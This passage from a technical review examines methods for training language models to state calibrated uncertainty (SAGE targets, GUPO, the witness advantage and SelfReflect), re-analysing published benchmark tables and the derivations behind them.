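| Benchmark | Target | Brier score | ECE | Rank correlation | Accuracy at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
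| MMLU-Pro | Top-answer frequency | 0.184 | 0.301 | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| MMLU-Pro | Semantic entropy | 0.214 | 0.316 | 0.090 | 0.180 |
| MMLU-Pro | Kernel language entropy | 0.068 | 0.205 | −0.010 | 0.180 |
| MMLU-Pro | SAGE | 0.037 | 0.113 | 0.572 | 0.570 |
| MATH-500 | Top-answer frequency | 0.155 | 0.252 | 0.515 | 0.700 |
| MATH-500 | Semantic entropy | 0.190 | 0.282 | 0.426 | 0.720 |
| MATH-500 | Kernel language entropy | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.451 | 0.720 |
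| MATH-500 | SAGE | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.463 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA | Top-answer frequency | 0.158 | 0.252 | 0.296 | 0.540 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.153 | 0.247 | 0.404 | 0.540 |
| TriviaQA | Kernel language entropy | 0.123 | 0.227 | 0.268 | 0.520 |
| TriviaQA | SAGE | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.617 | 0.650 |

SAGE has the best Brier score and ECE on all three benchmarks. But these scores probably compare each model's statements with its own target, so the four rows for each benchmark are scored against four different targets, and a target that varies little is easy to match. The last two columns allow a fairer comparison because they are based on whether answers are right or wrong.

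On those columns, the TriviaQA results clearly favour SAGE. On MATH-500 the four targets are close, and top-answer frequency has the highest rank correlation. The MATH-500 validation set has only 100 problems, and the accuracies in the paper's "@80", "@60" and "@50" columns are all multiples of 1/80, 1/60 and 1/50 respectively. The columns therefore seem to give accuracy on the most confident 80%, 60% and 50% of problems, although the paper describes them as thresholds on stated confidence. If so, SAGE leads kernel language entropy by only one problem in the "@50" column.

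SAGE's largest reported advantage, on MMLU-Pro, is also the least secure. SAGE scored 0.412 at 80 and kernel language entropy scored 0.163. If these are also accuracies on the most confident 80% of questions, SAGE's score means that at least 33% of all the answers were right. The kernel language entropy score means that at most 33% were right, even counting all of the least confident 20% as right. Both can hold for the same answers only if the model trained on kernel language entropy was right on all the questions it was least sure about, which is extremely unlikely. Shi and colleagues say they evaluated all methods on the same pool of answers, but these scores are evidence against that.

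### The sweep of the floor

Shi and colleagues also varied $c$ from 0 to 1 on MATH-500. They say that separating different answers completely ($c=0$) compresses the targets and leaves the model with no usable scale, and that a soft floor prevents this, but the formula implies the opposite.

With both exponents set to 1, SAGE's similarity table is a weighted average:

$$S_c=c\,L+(1-c)\,L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is $L$ with every similarity between different answers set to zero. Nikitin and colleagues list two properties of von Neumann entropy that settle how the target must respond to $c$. A change of basis leaves it the same, and it is concave, so the entropy of an average of tables is at least the average of their entropies.

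Reversing the signs of the rows and columns for all responses that give one answer is a change of basis, so it doesn't change the entropy. If we do this for every combination of answers and average the resulting tables, the similarities between different answers cancel and $L_0$ remains. Because entropy is concave, $L_0$ has at least as much entropy as $L$ and, by the same argument, as any $S_c$. Lowering $c$ mixes in more of $L_0$, so it can't lower the entropy of any group. If all the responses in a group give the same answer, changing $c$ has no effect.

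The table compares the formula's value for the six-answer group with the published results. The sixth column shows the variance of the targets, which is the Brier score a model would get if it always stated the average target.

| $c$ | Formula, six-answer group | Mean target | Mean stated uncertainty | Brier score | Brier score for a constant | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.193 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.057 | none |
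| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.275 | 0.164 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.524 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.377 | 0.347 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.463 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.470 | 0.497 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.451 |

Under the formula, the mean target cannot increase with $c$, but in the published table it rises from 0.19 to 0.47. No choice of text similarities can reconcile the two as long as the entropy is well defined.

The shape of the rise doesn't fit either. Because $S_c$ is a weighted average, concavity requires the mean target at $c=0.5$ to be at least 0.33, the midpoint of the values at the two ends, but the table gives 0.28.

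Labels swapped only in the sweep would not explain this, because all six published scores at $c=1$ match those for kernel language entropy in the comparison of targets, as they should. Training on one minus the formula's entropy would not fit the positive rank correlations, because the model would learn to state more uncertainty when its samples agree, although this target would rise with $c$ and curve the right way. The experiments probably used a calculation that differs from the published one in some other way.

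This undermines most of the explanation for the soft floor. If the code followed the formula, complete separation would give the highest targets, not compressed ones. If it didn't, the scores are for a target that the paper doesn't define. By the paper's numbers, the targets varied most at $c=0$, with a standard deviation of 0.24 compared with 0.16 at $c=0.8$, so a lack of variation can't explain why the model trained at $c=0$ ended up stating zero every time. Many targets may have been close to zero, which would have made zero the safest value to state.

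The choice of 0.8 is also less clear than it appears, because much of the fall in the Brier score came from targets that varied less. At 0.8, the trained model beat a constant prediction by only 0.006. The rank correlation was highest at 0.5, and at $c=0.9$ the Brier score, ECE and rank correlation were all slightly better than at 0.8.

### Whether semantic entropy fails

*Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from a team that overlaps with SAGE's, makes two further objections to semantic entropy. Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, not on how far apart their meanings are, so a near miss counts as much as a completely different answer. It also ignores rewards, so it doesn't indicate whether disagreement within a group gives the model anything to learn from.

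Both objections concern a different use of entropy. Some versions of GRPO make smaller updates on prompts with high semantic entropy because they treat disagreement among the answers as noise. The paper argues that these prompts often produce a useful mixture of right and wrong answers. It proposes weights based on the distances between answer embeddings and the variation in the answers' rewards.

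On a set of mathematics problems, semantic entropy had a rank correlation of 0.41 with gradient variance, compared with 0.58 and 0.61 for two distance-based measures. On olympiad problems, all three correlations were between 0.14 and 0.17. But semantic entropy tracked the model's success rate about as well as the distance-based measures did. Its correlation with success rate was −0.73 on the mathematics problems, compared with −0.66 and −0.73 for the other two, and −0.44 on the olympiad problems, compared with −0.47 and −0.45. These results give no reason to reject semantic entropy for training a model to state its uncertainty.

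The average distance between embedded answers, one of the proposed measures, would also repeat the problem with option letters. If all pairs have a similarity of 0.95, the average distance is 0.04 for both the six-answer group and six As.

### Rescaling group entropy to correctness

A poor scale is the easiest of these faults to repair, because a trainer can convert the entropy into another number before using it. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, do this with *Platt scaling*. They compute the von Neumann entropy $s$ of a group of embedded responses, then fit two constants, $a$ and $b$, on held-out questions with known answers so that

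$$t=\sigma(as+b)$$

predicts the chance that the model's answer is wrong. With $a=4$ and $b=-2$, for example, entropies of 0.13 and 0.54 become error probabilities of 0.19 and 0.54.

After the conversion, the number describes the usual error rate on questions with a given spread, rather than the spread itself. For example, questions the model always answers the same way might get a target of 0.15 because 15% of such answers are wrong. The conversion keeps the order of the entropies (as long as $a$ is positive), so it can't correct a kernel that gives a unanimous group higher entropy than a divided one. It also can't identify which of the consistent answers are wrong.

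Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The model received a reward of $1-\max(0.05,|u-t|)$ for stating uncertainty $u$ when the target was $t$. They compared this reward with a Brier reward based on whether each answer was right.

| Test questions | Training reward | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, same sources | none | 42.0% | 0.519 |
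| Trivia, same sources | Brier | 15.7% | 0.834 |
| Trivia, same sources | rescaled entropy | 7.2% | 0.815 |
| GSM8K | none | 32.2% | 0.538 |
| GSM8K | Brier | 33.3% | 0.669 |
| GSM8K | rescaled entropy | 3.2% | 0.667 |

The entropy target gave much better calibration but slightly worse discrimination, so its advantage is in the scale of the stated numbers. Part of that advantage may come from the training method. Each group contained 16 uncertainty statements about one fixed answer, so all 16 had the same outcome. Bereket and Leskovec showed that in this situation, GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation makes a model overconfident under a Brier reward. If Jenane and colleagues kept that division, their Brier baseline was weaker than it needed to be.

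The targets came from the original model. Jenane and colleagues trained only a small set of additional weights, which a developer can switch on after the original model has answered, so the targets need not go out of date.

A trainer with an answer key for every training question can measure correctness directly instead of estimating it from entropy. In *CALIBER* (2026), the target for confidence stated before answering is the share of right answers in the group, and the target for confidence stated afterwards is the correctness of the individual response. For the six-answer group, the share is 0.50 if A is right, 0.33 if B is right and 0 if D is right. Rescaled entropy gives the same target in all three cases, but it needs right-or-wrong labels only for the held-out questions used to fit the two constants.

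## How a group measurement becomes a training signal for each response

Giving every response the group's measured spread as its reward does not train the model under GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, so if all ten responses in a group earn 0.56, every advantage is 0. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a ten-step pilot run with a shared reward, in which the gradient was zero at every step.

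Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards give GRPO no training signal when every response in a group gets the same reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when $k$ of $G$ responses are right, GRPO's update is a contrast between the right and wrong responses multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This factor is 0.46 for three right answers out of ten, 0.30 for nine and 0 for ten. Bay and Yearick call groups that are all right or all wrong silent, and estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 problems with measured solve rates. A reward shared by the whole group makes every group silent, so the trainer has to turn the group measurement into a score that differs between responses.

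### Scoring each statement against the group

For stated uncertainty this is fairly easy, because responses to the same prompt usually state different numbers. Shi and colleagues use this in group-uncertainty preference optimisation (GUPO), the training method they pair with SAGE. Each response $i$ has an answer part $z_i$, including any reasoning, and an uncertainty statement $v_i$ that gives a number $u_i$. If $t$ is the group target, GUPO computes

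$$r_i=-(u_i-t)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(r_j/T)},\qquad \mathcal L=-\sum_i w_i\log\pi_\theta(v_i\mid x,z_i).$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are largest for the statements closest to the target. The constant $T$ controls how concentrated they are on those statements. Training treats the weights as fixed, so the model lowers the loss by making the highly weighted statements more probable.

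In the case study from the last section, the model's six answers are A, A, A, B, B and C, with stated uncertainties from 0.18 to 0.26. With a text similarity of 0.95, SAGE's target is 0.34.

| Answer | Stated uncertainty | Weight with $T=1$ | Weight with $T=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.165 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.19 | 0.166 | 0.07 |
| A | 0.21 | 0.166 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.167 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.168 | 0.24 |
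| C | 0.26 | 0.168 | 0.34 |

If all the weights were 1/6, the update would average to zero, because training a model on its own samples without favouring any of them leaves it unchanged on average. The model therefore learns only from differences between the weights, and with $T=1$ the weights are almost equal. Shi and colleagues don't list $T$ among their training settings.

None of the six responses states 0.34, so this update can only make 0.26 more common. Later groups may then contain higher numbers. If the model states the same number in every response, the weights are equal and GUPO also provides no training signal. That may be why, in the run with SAGE's floor at zero, the model ended up stating zero every time and never recovered.

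A small $T$ gives a stronger signal but brings back a problem with DPO's comparisons, because the weights then mostly reflect which statement came closest to the target. Suppose the model can't distinguish between the prompts in a set, the target is 0 for 70% of them and 1 for the rest, and every group contains the statements 0, 0.3 and 1. With $T=1$, the statements' average weights are 0.36, 0.37 and 0.26, so training slightly favours 0.3, the average target. With $T=0.1$, they are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, so training favours 0. A large $T$ reduces the problem because it makes the weights nearly linear in the squared error, which is a proper score.

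### Why the loss must not reach the answer

GUPO's loss covers only the words that state the uncertainty. In the case study, the response with the largest weight answers C, the rarest of the three answers. A loss on the whole response would make C more probable just because the number after it happened to be the highest.

Errors like that may average out over many groups. A worse problem appears if the trainer recomputes the target from the current model's answers, which is otherwise a good way to keep labels up to date. The model can then improve its score by varying its answers less, instead of by describing their spread more accurately. Suppose the target is the share of matching pairs among ten responses. Even a perfect description of $p_1$ misses this target by about 0.17 on a typical group, because of sampling noise. A model that always answers A and states that its answers always match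 has no error, so if the loss also trains the answer, it rewards giving the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is right.

Shi and colleagues compute their targets in advance from the original model, so changing the answers can't change the targets. This removes the incentive to collapse, but the targets become outdated as training changes the model.

Research on *majority voting* shows how such a collapse can happen. Majority voting gives a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise. A group with nine As and one B therefore gets the same advantages as if A were the right answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares voting with true labels for Qwen2.5-7B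 on AIME 2024 problems. The share of the most common answer rose much faster with voting, but accuracy didn't rise with it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that long training on rewards computed from a model's own outputs, such as majority votes, can make its performance collapse. GUPO doesn't reward agreement directly as voting does, so these results show what the incentive leads to, but not how quickly GUPO would reach that point.

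Zhang and colleagues, who developed LoVeC, argue that reinforcement learning should treat a sentence and its confidence score as one action, so that the model can revise the sentence for better calibration. This makes sense when the target is factuality, since a model that drops a doubtful claim may produce a better text. They also reward informativeness, presumably so that the model doesn't drop too much. But when the target is the spread of the answers, revising the answers changes the spread that the statement is supposed to describe.

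A trainer can still improve both accuracy and calibration in one run. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes a version of GRPO in which each response has two advantages. The advantage from the correctness reward applies only to the reasoning tokens, and the advantage from the calibration reward applies only to the confidence tokens. One variant uses the group's accuracy as its only calibration signal.

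Even with the loss masked, training can affect the answer, because the same parameters produce the answer and the uncertainty statement. Their order also matters. When Jang and colleagues had the model state its confidence before reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell below the original model's, and the drop was sharp without a KL penalty on the reasoning and answer. When the model stated its confidence at the end, accuracy improved even without the penalty. GUPO puts the statement after the answer and uses a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1.

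### GUPO against other methods

Shi and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used 400 training and 100 validation questions from MATH-500, 1,600 and 400 from TriviaQA, and 3,200 and 800 from MMLU-Pro. The table compares GUPO, using SAGE targets, with CSFT and LoVeC-DPO. The last two columns give accuracy on what seem to be the 80% and 50% of questions with the highest confidence.

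| Benchmark | Method | Brier score | ECE | Rank correlation | Accuracy, top 80% | Accuracy, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | CSFT | 0.045 | 0.120 | 0.195 | 0.347 | 0.380 |
| MMLU-Pro | LoVeC-DPO | 0.051 | 0.144 | 0.261 | 0.403 | 0.460 |
| MMLU-Pro | GUPO | 0.037 | 0.113 | 0.572 | 0.412 | 0.570 |
| MATH-500 | CSFT | 0.064 | 0.143 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.740 |
| MATH-500 | LoVeC-DPO | 0.121 | 0.220 | 0.352 | 0.600 | 0.660 |
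| MATH-500 | GUPO | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.463 | 0.613 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA | CSFT | 0.119 | 0.177 | 0.241 | 0.494 | 0.540 |
| TriviaQA | LoVeC-DPO | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.015 | 0.481 | 0.480 |
| TriviaQA | GUPO | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.617 | 0.506 | 0.650 |

GUPO ranks answers much better than the other two methods on MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, 130 of its 200 most confident answers were right, compared with 108 for CSFT. The closest competitor there was Direct Confidence Alignment, whose training target is the probability of the answer token in a single response. Although this method supposedly lacks the necessary information, it did well, reaching a rank correlation of 0.523 when the model reasoned first.

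On MATH-500, GUPO and CSFT are practically tied. CSFT had one more correct answer among the top 80 questions, GUPO had one more among the top 60, and both had 37 among the top 50. CSFT's rank correlation was 0.037 higher, but that difference is within random variation. Shi and colleagues used one random seed, and they report SAGE's rank correlation on MATH-500 as 0.513 in their discussion but 0.463 in their tables.

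Shi and colleagues also trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH-500. Rank correlation rose from −0.036 to 0.440 for the 3B model and from 0.381 to 0.485 for the 7B model. The number of right answers on the 7B model's top 80 questions fell from 47 to 45. Oddly, the 7B model's answers were no more accurate than the 1.5B model's. The paper says all methods were evaluated on the same pool of sampled answers, so the three model sizes may have shared one pool too. If they did, the results for the larger models are weaker evidence about whether each model learned to describe the spread of its own answers.

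### What the calibration scores measure

GUPO's most impressive results are its Brier scores and calibration errors. These almost certainly measure how closely the stated uncertainty matches the group target, not how well it predicts whether an answer is correct.

The MATH-500 accuracies rule out the second reading. Of GUPO's 50 most confident answers, 13 were wrong, while 12 of the next 30 were right. Any confidences that rank the answers in this order must have a Brier score of at least 0.07 against right-or-wrong labels, but the reported score is 0.020.

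The run with SAGE's floor at zero shows this even more clearly. The model stated zero uncertainty on every question, so its Brier score against right-or-wrong labels would equal its error rate. At least 35 of its 100 answers were wrong, so that score would be at least 0.35, but the paper reports 0.083. Scoring against the targets would instead give the average squared target, which is 0.095 when calculated from the published mean and standard deviation. Likewise, the ECE would be the average target, 0.193, and the paper reports 0.178. We'd expect small differences like these if the target statistics cover all 500 questions and the scores cover only the validation set.

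The results for the three model sizes are also consistent with this interpretation. For each size, Shi and colleagues report a gap between the average stated uncertainty and the average group target that nearly equals the ECE.

| Model | ECE before training | Gap before training | ECE after training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.546 | 0.526 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| 3B | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
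| 7B | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

ECE equals the gap between two averages when the errors in all bins have the same sign. ECE measured against correctness would instead track the gap between confidence and accuracy.

These scores are relevant because GUPO is trained to match the group target, but that also tilts the comparison in its favor. LoVeC-DPO is trained for factuality and the original CSFT for the share of correct answers, so there was little reason to expect either to match SAGE's numbers. On MATH-500, both scored worse than a model that always stated the average target, and GUPO scored only slightly better than that model. The comparison with CSFT is fairer if Shi and colleagues trained CSFT on the SAGE targets.

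The gap before training also casts doubt on the claim that GUPO reduces overconfidence. For the 1.5B model, the gap was 0.526 and the average target was about 0.38. Since uncertainty can't be negative, the untrained model must have stated an average uncertainty of about 0.9, which is far too high. A small model may well have written its confidence where the prompt asked for its uncertainty. Much of the improvement on MATH-500 would then come from learning to report uncertainty instead of confidence.

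The amount of training is also puzzling. The listed settings are 0.3 passes through the data, 16 prompts per update and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For MATH-500, this gives seven or eight updates. Runs from the same checkpoint with different floors ended with average stated uncertainties from 0 to 0.50. That is a large spread for so few small updates, so the listed settings are probably incomplete.

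### Giving each answer its share of the error

If the aim is to change the spread of answers itself, a response contains only an answer, with no number to compare with the target. Several different answers may be good, so the trainer has to work out which ones the model gives too often and which too rarely.

Arabi and colleagues study this using prompts that specify a distribution and request one draw from it. Models can often describe such a distribution but can't sample from it accurately. When the prompt gave a coin's probability of heads as 0.005, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct assigned heads a probability of 0.678.

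Let $q(a)$ be the target probability of answer $a$ and $\pi(a)$ the model's probability. The squared distance between the two distributions is

$$D=\sum_a\big(\pi(a)-q(a)\big)^2=\sum_a\pi(a)^2-2\sum_a\pi(a)q(a)+\sum_a q(a)^2 .$$

The first term is the collision probability, so two draws are enough for an unbiased estimate of $D$. The derivative of $D$ with respect to $\pi(a)$ is $2(\pi(a)-q(a))$. If every response that answers $a$ gets the advantage $2(q(a)-\pi(a))$, the expected update therefore follows the gradient that reduces $D$. The trainer doesn't know $\pi(a)$ but can estimate it from the other responses in the group:

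$$A_i=2\left(q(a_i)-\frac{n_{a_i}-1}{G-1}\right),$$

where $n_{a_i}$ is the number of responses with the same answer as response $i$. Arabi and colleagues call this the *witness advantage*, after the witness function, which shows where two distributions differ. The fraction is the *leave-one-out frequency*, the share of the other $G-1$ responses that agree with response $i$.

Suppose the model has $p_1$, the target is $p_2$, and a group of ten contains nine As and one B. For each A, eight of the other nine responses agree, so the advantage is $2(0.30-0.89)=-1.18$. For the B, none agree, and the advantage is $2(0.25-0)=+0.50$. Subtracting the group mean leaves −0.17 for each A and +1.51 for the B. Training therefore makes A less common and B more common, which moves the model toward the target. Arabi and colleagues skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the size of the advantage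 shows how far the model is from the target.

Leaving out the response itself matters because including it would make every answer look more common than it is, especially rare answers. In the example, the advantage of the B response would fall from 0.50 to 0.30, while that of each A response would barely change. This would push the model towards giving fewer different answers.

Subtracting the group mean pushes the model in the same direction, but more weakly. Arabi and colleagues prove that, for a model able to represent any distribution, the subtraction moves the optimum by a total variation distance of at most $1/(G-2)$. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it is 0.60 between $p_1$ and $p_2$. With groups of ten and $p_2$ as the target, the ideal model would answer A 30.6% of the time instead of 30%. Groups of two are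 useless because the leave-one-out frequencies cancel, and the best policy is then always to give the most likely answer.

### Scores that keep less information

Arabi and colleagues tested a simpler way to avoid zero advantages, which splits 256 responses into four subgroups of 64, scores each subgroup by its distance from the target, and compares the four scores. The advantages are no longer zero, but all 64 responses in a subgroup get the same advantage, whatever their answers. The signal is also weak. The rewards in a batch had an average standard deviation of 0.031, compared with 0.140 for the witness advantage, although the second figure includes differences between prompts.

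The subgroup score is also biased. Even a perfect sampler won't match the target exactly in 64 draws, and the score penalises it for the mismatch. Suppose one answer has probability 0.90 and 64 rare answers share the remaining 0.10 equally. A model that samples from this distribution has an expected distance of 0.106, while a model that never gives a rare answer has a distance of exactly 0.100. Training on this score can therefore favour removing the rare answers.

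Another option is to keep only the sign of the witness advantage. Each answer then has its own signal, but the signal doesn't show the size of the error, which is a problem for rare answers. In a group of 64, an answer's leave-one-out frequency is either 0 or at least 1/63. If its target probability is below 1/63, the sign is positive when no other response gives that answer and negative otherwise, whatever the target is. The average sign is zero when the answer has an even chance of appearing among the other 63 responses, which happens at a probability of about 0.011. An answer with a target probability of 0.001 would therefore keep getting a positive average signal until its probability reached about 0.011.

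The experiments support this. On the Zipf training targets, which have a few common outcomes and many rare ones, the median distance ended at 0.60 with signs and 0.10 with the full witness advantage. On the other training targets, the medians were similar, at 0.151 and 0.132, and signs did better for the coin, geometric and Poisson families. The subgroup score ended at 0.55 on those targets, where the untrained model started.

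### Results of the witness advantage

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 distributions from five families, using 600 updates with groups of 64. Training took about one GPU-hour. They measured error by *excess distance*, which is the total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would get with the same number of draws. The table compares the witness advantage with cross-entropy training on the full target distributions. The first two rows leave out the Zipf family. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

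| | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess distance, training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Excess distance, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Excess distance, new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

The witness advantage removed 79% of the excess distance on the training targets, 67% on new parameters and 36% on new families. Cross-entropy fitted the first two sets better but badly damaged the model's other abilities. Baldelli and colleagues also saw abilities decline after cross-entropy training, mainly in arithmetic.

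Still, the comparison doesn't show that cross-entropy has to cause this damage. The cross-entropy run had no KL penalty and a learning rate five times as high, and Arabi and colleagues didn't try to tune it to preserve the model's abilities. They point out that earlier work with a similar loss trained small adapters for at most 50 steps and reported little change on a conversation benchmark. A fair test would give both methods the same KL penalty and tune the learning rate separately for each.

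The 36% figure for new families is weak evidence that the model learned to read an unfamiliar distribution and sample from it. Most of the gain came from two of the five families. Excess distance fell from 0.606 to 0.139 for the logarithmic series, which resembles the geometric distributions in the training set, and from 0.662 to 0.436 for the maximum of several dice. It didn't improve at all for the number of empty boxes after balls land at random. A model trained on a single geometric distribution removed 33% of the excess distance on the same test, although it got worse on two families. Even training with the subgroup score removed 25% to 31%, depending on group size, and its confidence intervals overlapped with those of the witness advantage.

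Changing the sampling temperature was less effective, removing only 19% of the excess distance even with the best temperature for each target, chosen using the target distribution itself. Rewarding varied answers regardless of the target raised excess distance on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663. A model can be too varied as well as too repetitive, for example if it often answers heads for the coin that should almost never land on heads.

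The results were stronger for distributions over at most six options. Arabi and colleagues trained on draws from urns and on survey questions with stated answer shares from different countries. Excess distance fell from 0.33 to 0.04 on new urns and from 0.26 to 0.03 on new survey questions. On a task about the book preferences of demographic groups, which wasn't in the training data, it fell from 0.48 to 0.15. When the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the urn's contents or the respondent's country, excess distance fell from 0.31 to 0.11. This training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 percentage points.

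### When nobody knows the target

The witness advantage needs a known target distribution $q$. A prompt can supply one for a die or a survey question, but for most questions there is no agreed share of replies that should be A. Using the model's own answer distribution as $q$ doesn't help, because every answer's advantage then averages to zero. A target that puts all its probability on the right answer would train the model to have no spread in its answers.

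The leave-one-out frequency doesn't need a known target, and a trainer could also use it for stated confidence. In the group A, A, A, B, B, C, two of the other five responses agree with each A, one agrees with each B and none agree with the C. The trainer could compare the confidence stated after each A with 0.40, after each B with 0.20 and after the C with 0. If a squared penalty applies only to the stated confidence, the model minimizes the expected penalty by stating its own probability of giving that answer, as it does with one fresh sample. This result follows from the definitions, not from a published experiment. Unlike SAGE, this method would give the six responses different targets according to their answers, and it would need no samples beyond the group.

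## Whether a model can state its spread without sampling

Every training target in the last two sections is computed from a group of responses, but a user usually sees only one. When a model writes "I'm 70% sure" in that response, it has no other samples to count. The number has to come from the model's internal state, the values its layers have computed from the text so far. If that state doesn't distinguish prompts that produce $p_1$ from prompts that produce $p_2$, the model can only state an average, even if its training targets were accurate.

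Even if the state does distinguish them, the model may be unable to put the difference into words. A trainer can read the probabilities of a single-letter answer directly, but the model has no direct access to them when it generates later tokens. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, later positions can draw on the intermediate layers at earlier positions, but the final probabilities affect them only through the letter that was sampled. To state its spread, the model must therefore represent it in an intermediate layer and have learned to turn that representation into a number.

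### Summarising a whole answer distribution

The hardest version of the task is to describe every answer the model might give. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, the current version of the paper with the Paris and Toulouse example, define what a faithful description would be. Let $A^{(1:N)}$ be $N$ sampled answers, $S$ a summary and $B$ a further answer from the same model. The summary is ideal if it carries as much information about $B$ as the samples do:

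$$I\big(A^{(1:N)};B\big)=I(S;B),\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p\big(B\mid A^{(1:N)}\big)=p(B\mid S).$$

For the model with $p_2$, the statement "A 30%, B and C 25% each, D 20%" would pass given enough samples. "Probably A" would fail, and so would "A, B, C or D", because it omits how likely each option is. A stated entropy of 1.38 nats would also fail, since it doesn't name the answers. Because this definition requires the whole distribution, a model could fail the test but still be able to state its collision probability.

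To measure how far a summary falls short, Kirchhof and colleagues sample a new answer, hide one word and use a second language model to predict it twice, once given the summary and once given 50 sampled answers. In their illustration, the hidden word is the surname in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901". The second model gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 with the summary and 0.78 with the samples. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over words, answers and questions. A lower score is better.

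The score rated a good summary above a slightly incomplete one in 93% of pairs, compared with 47% for a language model asked to judge the summaries directly. The score is less sensitive to the percentages in a summary. In 20% of pairs, it did not rate a summary with the right percentages above one that merely joined the options with "or".

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models on 3,000 factual questions. The table shows five of the models, with scores multiplied by 1,000. The second column gives the share of questions on which the model always gave the same answer. The greedy answer is the one a model gives when it always chooses the most probable next token.

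| Model | Always same answer | Greedy answer | Prompted summary | Summary after chain of thought | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |

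Summarising 20 samples beat the greedy answer for every model except the smallest, where they tied. On one set of questions, the models' summaries scored slightly better than summaries that people wrote from the samples, at 88 against 90. So the models can write faithful summaries when given the samples. Without the samples, asking for a summary never improved a model's average by more than two points and often made it worse. Generating ten samples and summarising them wasn't much slower than a chain of thought, taking 3.7 seconds on average compared with 2.5.

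The greedy answer is hard to beat because it is the ideal summary whenever all the samples agree. The prompted summaries did worse mostly because they added alternatives that the model never gave. For example, when asked when the artist Tatsuo Miyajima had his first solo exhibition, Qwen2.5 72B answered 1988 in all ten samples shown. In its chain-of-thought summary, the model gave 1988 as the most likely year but added that it could have been as early as 1986.

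On 36% of all questions, the samples agreed but the chain-of-thought summary was unsure. That is two-thirds of the questions on which the samples agreed. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that these summaries are sure or unsure almost independently of the samples. The published shares for each dataset allow a closer look:

| Dataset | Samples agreed | Summary unsure when samples agreed | Summary unsure when samples differed |
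|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 85% | 58% | 81% |
| Natural Questions | 56% | 71% | 80% |
| SimpleQA | 22% | 91% | 88% |

There is some relationship on TriviaQA but none on SimpleQA, the hardest of the three datasets. The summaries expressed less certainty on harder datasets, but a model could produce that pattern by recognising obscure questions, without access to its own answer distribution.

The prompts may explain part of the failure, because they ask the model to summarise "all possible answers to this question", not the answers it would give if asked repeatedly. A model that mentions 1986 may be following that instruction reasonably well. The four reasoning models in the study also did worse with prompted summaries than with greedy answers, but they reasoned before summarising, while the samples came from answers without reasoning. For two of them, QwQ 32B and a distilled version of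 DeepSeek R1, the researchers found no way to turn the reasoning off and sampled from a different model, Qwen2.5 32B, so those two results can't show whether a model can describe its own answers.

Kirchhof and colleagues then had Qwen3 8B summarise its own samples for 10,000 questions and fine-tuned it to write those summaries directly. After 20 passes over Natural Questions, the score on the training questions had improved from 93 to 87 (lower is better). On held-out questions from the same dataset it only improved from 94 to 93, and on TriviaQA it worsened from 95 to 98, so the model had apparently memorised summaries. Five passes gave the best held-out result, a two-point improvement on Natural Questions. Training on TriviaQA summaries improved Natural Questions by the same amount but made TriviaQA a point worse. This pattern fits a model that has learned to hedge more in general, which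 helps on the dataset where answers vary more.

DPO, with the summary as the preferred response and the greedy answer as the rejected one, was no better. This is probably because the two responses are nearly the same text when the samples agree, so their gradients mostly cancel. Almost all of the training signal then comes from questions where the preferred response hedges, and little of it discourages hedging.

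### Reading the spread from hidden states

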